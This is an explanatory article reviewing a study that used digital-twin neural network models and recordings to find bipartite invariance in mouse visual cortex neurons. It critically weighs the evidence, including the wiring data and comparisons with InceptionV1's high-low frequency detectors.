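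The first public description was a conference poster by Ding, Tran and colleagues (2022), *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*. As its title suggests, the poster treated the effect as a local version of the phase invariance of complex cells. The full study, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in February 2026, makes broader claims about textures, object borders and wiring.

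### A loop between the mouse and a model

On the first day, an awake mouse with its head fixed saw 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second. A microscope recorded the activity of thousands of excitatory neurons in layers 2 and 3, near the surface of the cortex, using a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active.

Overnight, the researchers trained four copies of a small network to predict the responses. All the neurons share three convolutional layers, and each neuron has its own weights for combining the layers' outputs at one position in the image. Other parts of the model correct for eye movements, running and pupil size. Neuroscientists call this kind of model a digital twin.

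For photographs outside the training set, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice. This correlation is adjusted for how much a neuron's response varies between showings of the same picture, so the model captured about half of the predictable variation in a typical neuron's responses.

The researchers then used feature visualization on each model neuron to find its most exciting image. They made 20 noisy copies of this image and changed all of them together to minimise

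L = (1/20) Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, r* is the response to the most exciting image, and d is the distance between two images, pixel by pixel. The first term disappears once every image reaches 85% of r*. The second rewards a larger distance between the two most similar images. If it rewarded the average distance instead, the images could collapse into a few clusters of near copies. For each neuron, the researchers used the largest λ that kept all 20 images above 85%. They call the results varied exciting inputs.

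*Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains the choice of 85% as the threshold. A standard model of a complex cell responds at least that strongly to a Gabor patch of the preferred orientation and frequency at every phase. For an ideal simple cell, whose response falls with the cosine of the phase, the same threshold allows a phase shift of only about 32° in either direction. In tests on simulated cells, the method produced nearly identical patches for simple cells and patches of many phases for complex cells, as expected.

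On the second day, the same mice saw the synthesized images. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the most exciting image, close to the predicted 85%. For most of these mice, the researchers had chosen neurons from the more invariant half of the population, but they report similar results for randomly chosen neurons.

The researchers tested whether a neuron responds to all 20 images because the mouse can't see the differences between them. They showed the mice pairs of images designed for the same neuron and trained a classifier to use the activity of all the recorded neurons to identify which image in a pair was shown. Its median accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

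### A fixed part and a variable part

For some neurons, the 20 images were almost identical, as for a simple cell. For a small number, they differed only in phase, as for a complex cell. Other neurons responded to crops from anywhere in one large texture. Many neurons combined two of these behaviours, so that one part of the receptive field responded to any crop of a particular texture, while the other part required a fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance.

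To test the description, they built new images from a formula:

image = m_V T + m_F I*

Here T is a random crop from a texture optimized for the neuron, and I* is the neuron's most exciting image. The masks m_V and m_F select the variable and fixed parts, respectively. In a simpler version, the texture fills the whole receptive field. The table shows how strongly the mouse neurons responded to these images and to two sets of controls, compared with the original varied images.

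| Image | Recorded response |
|---|---|
| Texture in one part, fixed pattern in the other | 86% |
| Texture over the whole receptive field | 31% |
| Most exciting image, altered in random directions | 55% |
| Patches of photographs similar to the most exciting image | 63% |

The last two sets were closer, pixel by pixel, to the most exciting image than any of the varied images were, yet they produced weaker responses. The neurons' tolerance therefore depends on the kind of change, not just its size.

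The textured part contributes more to the response than the fixed part. Blanking out the textured part of the most exciting image reduced the response to 33%, while blanking out the fixed part reduced it only to 74%. Filling the fixed part with random pieces of photographs reduced the response to 55%, so the wrong pattern may suppress the neuron. The 55% and 74% figures are only roughly comparable, because the replacement test used the constructed images rather than the most exciting image, and blanking out one part left some of it visible near the border.

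The researchers also considered simpler explanations. Models trained on trials with little eye movement gave the same result as models trained on trials with more, which suggests that the invariance did not come from errors in the model's estimate of where the eye was pointing. Such errors could make a neuron seem to tolerate shifts when the picture had only moved on the retina. Recordings with electrodes, which detect electrical activity directly, showed similar levels of invariance, so the microscope is unlikely to have created the effect. The two parts also did not line up with the centre and surround of a classical receptive field.

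Two alternative formulas worked less well. One used a texture in each part, and the other blended a texture and a fixed pattern over the whole receptive field. This is good evidence that the receptive field is divided in space, although neurons do not separate clearly into bipartite and ordinary types. On an index of tolerance to local shifts, V1 neurons covered a continuous range with a median of 0.65, compared with medians of 0.53 for simulated simple cells and 0.87 for simulated complex cells.

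A bipartite receptive field might also help explain the shift in preferred orientation that Ayzenshtat and colleagues found between coarse and fine gratings. If a neuron's coarse and fine parts have different preferred angles, its preference could shift without the tilted filter in the Ayzenshtat model. Ding and colleagues do not report testing this.

### Frequency and object borders

The variable part preferred a higher median frequency than the fixed part in 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, and a lower one in 5%. The same procedure produced only marginal differences for simulated simple and complex cells, so the procedure alone does not create the bias.

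In the tests with gratings, even the high-frequency patterns were coarse. The researchers counted a pattern as high-frequency if it repeated every 6° to 16° of the visual field, and as low-frequency if it repeated every 16° to 58°. A thumb at arm's length covers about 2°, so the barbs of a feather would usually be far too fine to fall in either range.

The researchers tested whether the two parts line up with objects, using 11,788 bird photographs in which people had marked each bird's outline. The model predicted each neuron's response to more than a million crops. For 51% of the neurons, the division between the two parts matched the bird's outline better in the 100 crops predicted to excite the neuron most than in 100 random ones. The reverse was true for 5%.

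Next, they replaced the birds and backgrounds with gratings but kept the outlines. A quarter of the images contained a single grating with no border. The rest contained two gratings that differed in frequency, orientation or both. The table shows which type of image contained the crop that most excited each neuron.

| Type of image | Share of V1 neurons |
|---|---|
| One grating, no border | 0.9% |
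| Border in frequency only | 39.2% |
| Border in orientation only | 21.6% |
| Border in both | 38.3% |

If the neurons had no preference, each type would account for about a quarter. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single grating (83% and 75%). The V1 neurons therefore do prefer borders in the model, but the table shows only which crop won for each neuron, not by how much. A slight but consistent advantage could produce the same percentages.

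The grating images also separate frequency from objects, because either the bird or the background could have the finer grating. The variable part tended to cover the finer grating in both cases. Like InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, these neurons respond to a change in texture rather than to objects as such.

Frequency had little effect in natural images. When the researchers changed the content of one part and kept the other fixed, the median correlation between frequency and predicted response was 0.09 for the variable part and −0.14 for the fixed part. Both correlations have the expected sign, but frequency explained at most about 2% of the variation for a typical neuron. The particular pattern or texture evidently matters much more than its frequency alone.

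In a University of Göttingen press release, Andreas Tolias, who led the study, described the neurons' responses as "precisely the kinds of signals needed to separate an object from its background". The signals could be useful for that, and earlier behavioural experiments found that mice can use texture to pick out a figure. But the results on birds and gratings are the model's predictions. The researchers did not show these crops to the mice or test whether the mice use the neurons to find objects.

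### How much depends on the model

Ding and colleagues designed the images with a convolutional network, and such networks can develop texture and border units by themselves. They trained the model only to predict the recorded responses, without any labels. This avoids the problem of first training it to classify ImageNet photographs, which could have given it high-low frequency detectors.

They also repeated the synthesis with different random starting weights, another architecture, another measure of the difference between images, and another method of generating them. Each neuron's new images resembled its original images much more than those of other neurons. This result and the recordings from the second day make it unlikely that the two-part structure is an artifact of one model.

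Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) describe a related risk in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* and cite the mouse study as an example of research with digital twins. They trained twins of mouse V1 with eight different image-processing networks and examined their hidden layers. Two of the twins predicted neurons' responses almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533, but a simple classifier could read a grating's orientation from the first twin's hidden layer with 78% accuracy and from the second's with only 61%.

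A twin that predicts accurately therefore may not work like the cortex inside. This matters less for the varied images, because they depend on the model's predictions and the researchers tested them in mice. It would be a serious problem for inferring the wiring of bipartite neurons from the model's weights, the approach the Circuits researchers took with InceptionV1.

### Evidence from the wiring

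To study the wiring, Ding and colleagues used MICrONS, a dataset from one mouse. It combines recordings of more than 75,000 neurons with an electron-microscope reconstruction of the same tissue that shows individual synapses. They selected 19 neurons in layers 2 and 3 of V1 and traced their outgoing connections to 570 other neurons, which gave 706 connected pairs.

If invariance grows along connections, as Hubel and Wiesel proposed, the receiving neuron in a connected pair should tend to be more invariant than the sending one. Ding and colleagues measured invariance with a diversity index, based on how much a neuron's 20 images differ. The index is 0 for an ideal simple cell and 1 for an ideal complex cell.

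On average, the index rose by 0.16 from the sending neuron to the receiving one. It rose by 0.14 in 18,162 comparison pairs, in which the second neuron's dendrite passed within 5 micrometres of the sending neuron's axon but formed no synapse with it. Most of the increase therefore arose because the 19 sending neurons were less invariant than the neurons around them, whether or not they were connected.

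The evidence for Hubel and Wiesel's idea rests on the remaining 0.02, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). It is also harder to interpret than it looks. Before comparing the pairs, the researchers subtracted each sending neuron's average increase over all its pairs, connected or not. Writing D for the diversity index, the adjusted increase is

(D_receiver − D_sender) − (average D_receiver − D_sender) = D_receiver − average D_receiver

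plus a constant that is the same for every pair. The sending neuron's own index cancels out, so the difference of 0.02 should mean that neurons connect to slightly more invariant targets than they could have reached by chance. But a separate comparison found no difference between the average index of the connected partners and that of the controls. The explanation may be that the first analysis gives more weight to pairs with several synapses. Either way, the preference for more invariant targets is weak at best.

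A second result is consistent with this. Less invariant sending neurons tended to form more synapses per millimetre of axon running alongside other neurons' dendrites. The rank correlation was −0.49, but with only 19 sending neurons, a few unusual ones could change it considerably.

The true effect may be larger than the measured one, because random measurement errors would usually make a real difference look smaller. The MICrONS mouse had watched mostly films, so the researchers trained one model on its responses to films, used it to predict responses to photographs, and trained a second model on those predictions. In three other mice, they compared diversity indices obtained this way with indices from a model trained directly on photographs. The correlation was 0.46, so the two versions shared only about a fifth of their variation.

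Even a large difference would not confirm Hubel and Wiesel's scheme, in which several simple cells with staggered receptive fields excite the same complex cell. The data cover 706 pairs and 570 receiving neurons, or little more than one known input per neuron on average, so they cannot show which inputs a neuron combines. Connected neurons did prefer more similar images than unconnected neighbours did, as the scheme predicts. The wiring data are consistent with growing invariance but do not show how a neuron acquires it. Ding and colleagues expect to test how several inputs combine once researchers have checked more of the reconstruction.

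### The parallel with high-low frequency detectors

Ding and colleagues write that the bipartite neurons closely resemble the high-low frequency detectors of InceptionV1, and suggest that brains and artificial networks may share this way of detecting borders. In their 2025 abstract, they made the stronger suggestion that universal visual representations govern both. They left this out of the published study's abstract, and the more cautious version fits the evidence better.

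| | InceptionV1 | Mouse V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finer side | Fine texture in general | Any crop of one preferred texture |
| Coarser side | Smooth areas in general | One particular coarse pattern |
| How common | 15 of 256 units in mixed3a | Finer variable part in 77% of sampled neurons |

The first row is a fairly good match, since both systems tolerate changes in the position of the fine detail. The mouse neurons are more selective, though. Replacing a neuron's preferred texture with another neuron's reduced the response to 74%.

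The second row shows the main difference. A high-low frequency detector should respond about equally to many smooth backgrounds, but a bipartite neuron needs a specific pattern in its coarser part, and its response weakened when that pattern was allowed to vary. In this part, the neuron behaves more like a simple cell than like the smooth side of a high-low frequency detector.

Based on the third row, the two discoveries may differ in kind. The units in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* form one small family of rotated copies. The mouse study reports a tendency across most of the population and does not identify a similar family.

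The mechanisms could also differ. A high-low frequency detector needs inhibition to reject uniform textures and reversed borders. In the mouse study, the search was for images that excite a neuron, and the wiring analysis includes only excitatory cells, so the study cannot show whether inhibition sharpens the border in the same way.

Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied suppression directly in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*. Several of them also worked on the mouse study. They trained digital twins of 443 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4, a later visual area, and searched for the most and least exciting images for each neuron. Many neurons fired steadily even when the monkey looked at a blank grey screen. One kind of feature raised this activity and a different kind lowered it. The researchers found the same behaviour in mice.

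This shows that suppression in the visual cortex can be specific to a feature, as it is in the network. For a neuron wired like a high-low frequency detector, the least exciting image should be the preferred border with its two sides swapped. The monkey results don't show bipartite invariance, because the exciting and suppressing features appear in separate images instead of side by side in one.

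No other laboratory seems to have published a replication of the bipartite result in mice or primates. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports that two studies that used digital twins to map the invariances of macaque V1 neurons recovered invariances that were already known. It also warns that such methods are limited by the accuracy of the twin.

Suitable models of macaque neurons already exist. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), for instance, uses twins of 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4 to describe in words what each neuron responds to. However, the macaque twins of Karantzas and colleagues use layers from networks already trained to classify photographs, and the layers used for V4 stay fixed. They come from a ResNet-50, and a close relative of that network contains high-low frequency detectors. A high-low pattern that these twins produced for a monkey's neuron could therefore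 have come from the classifier.
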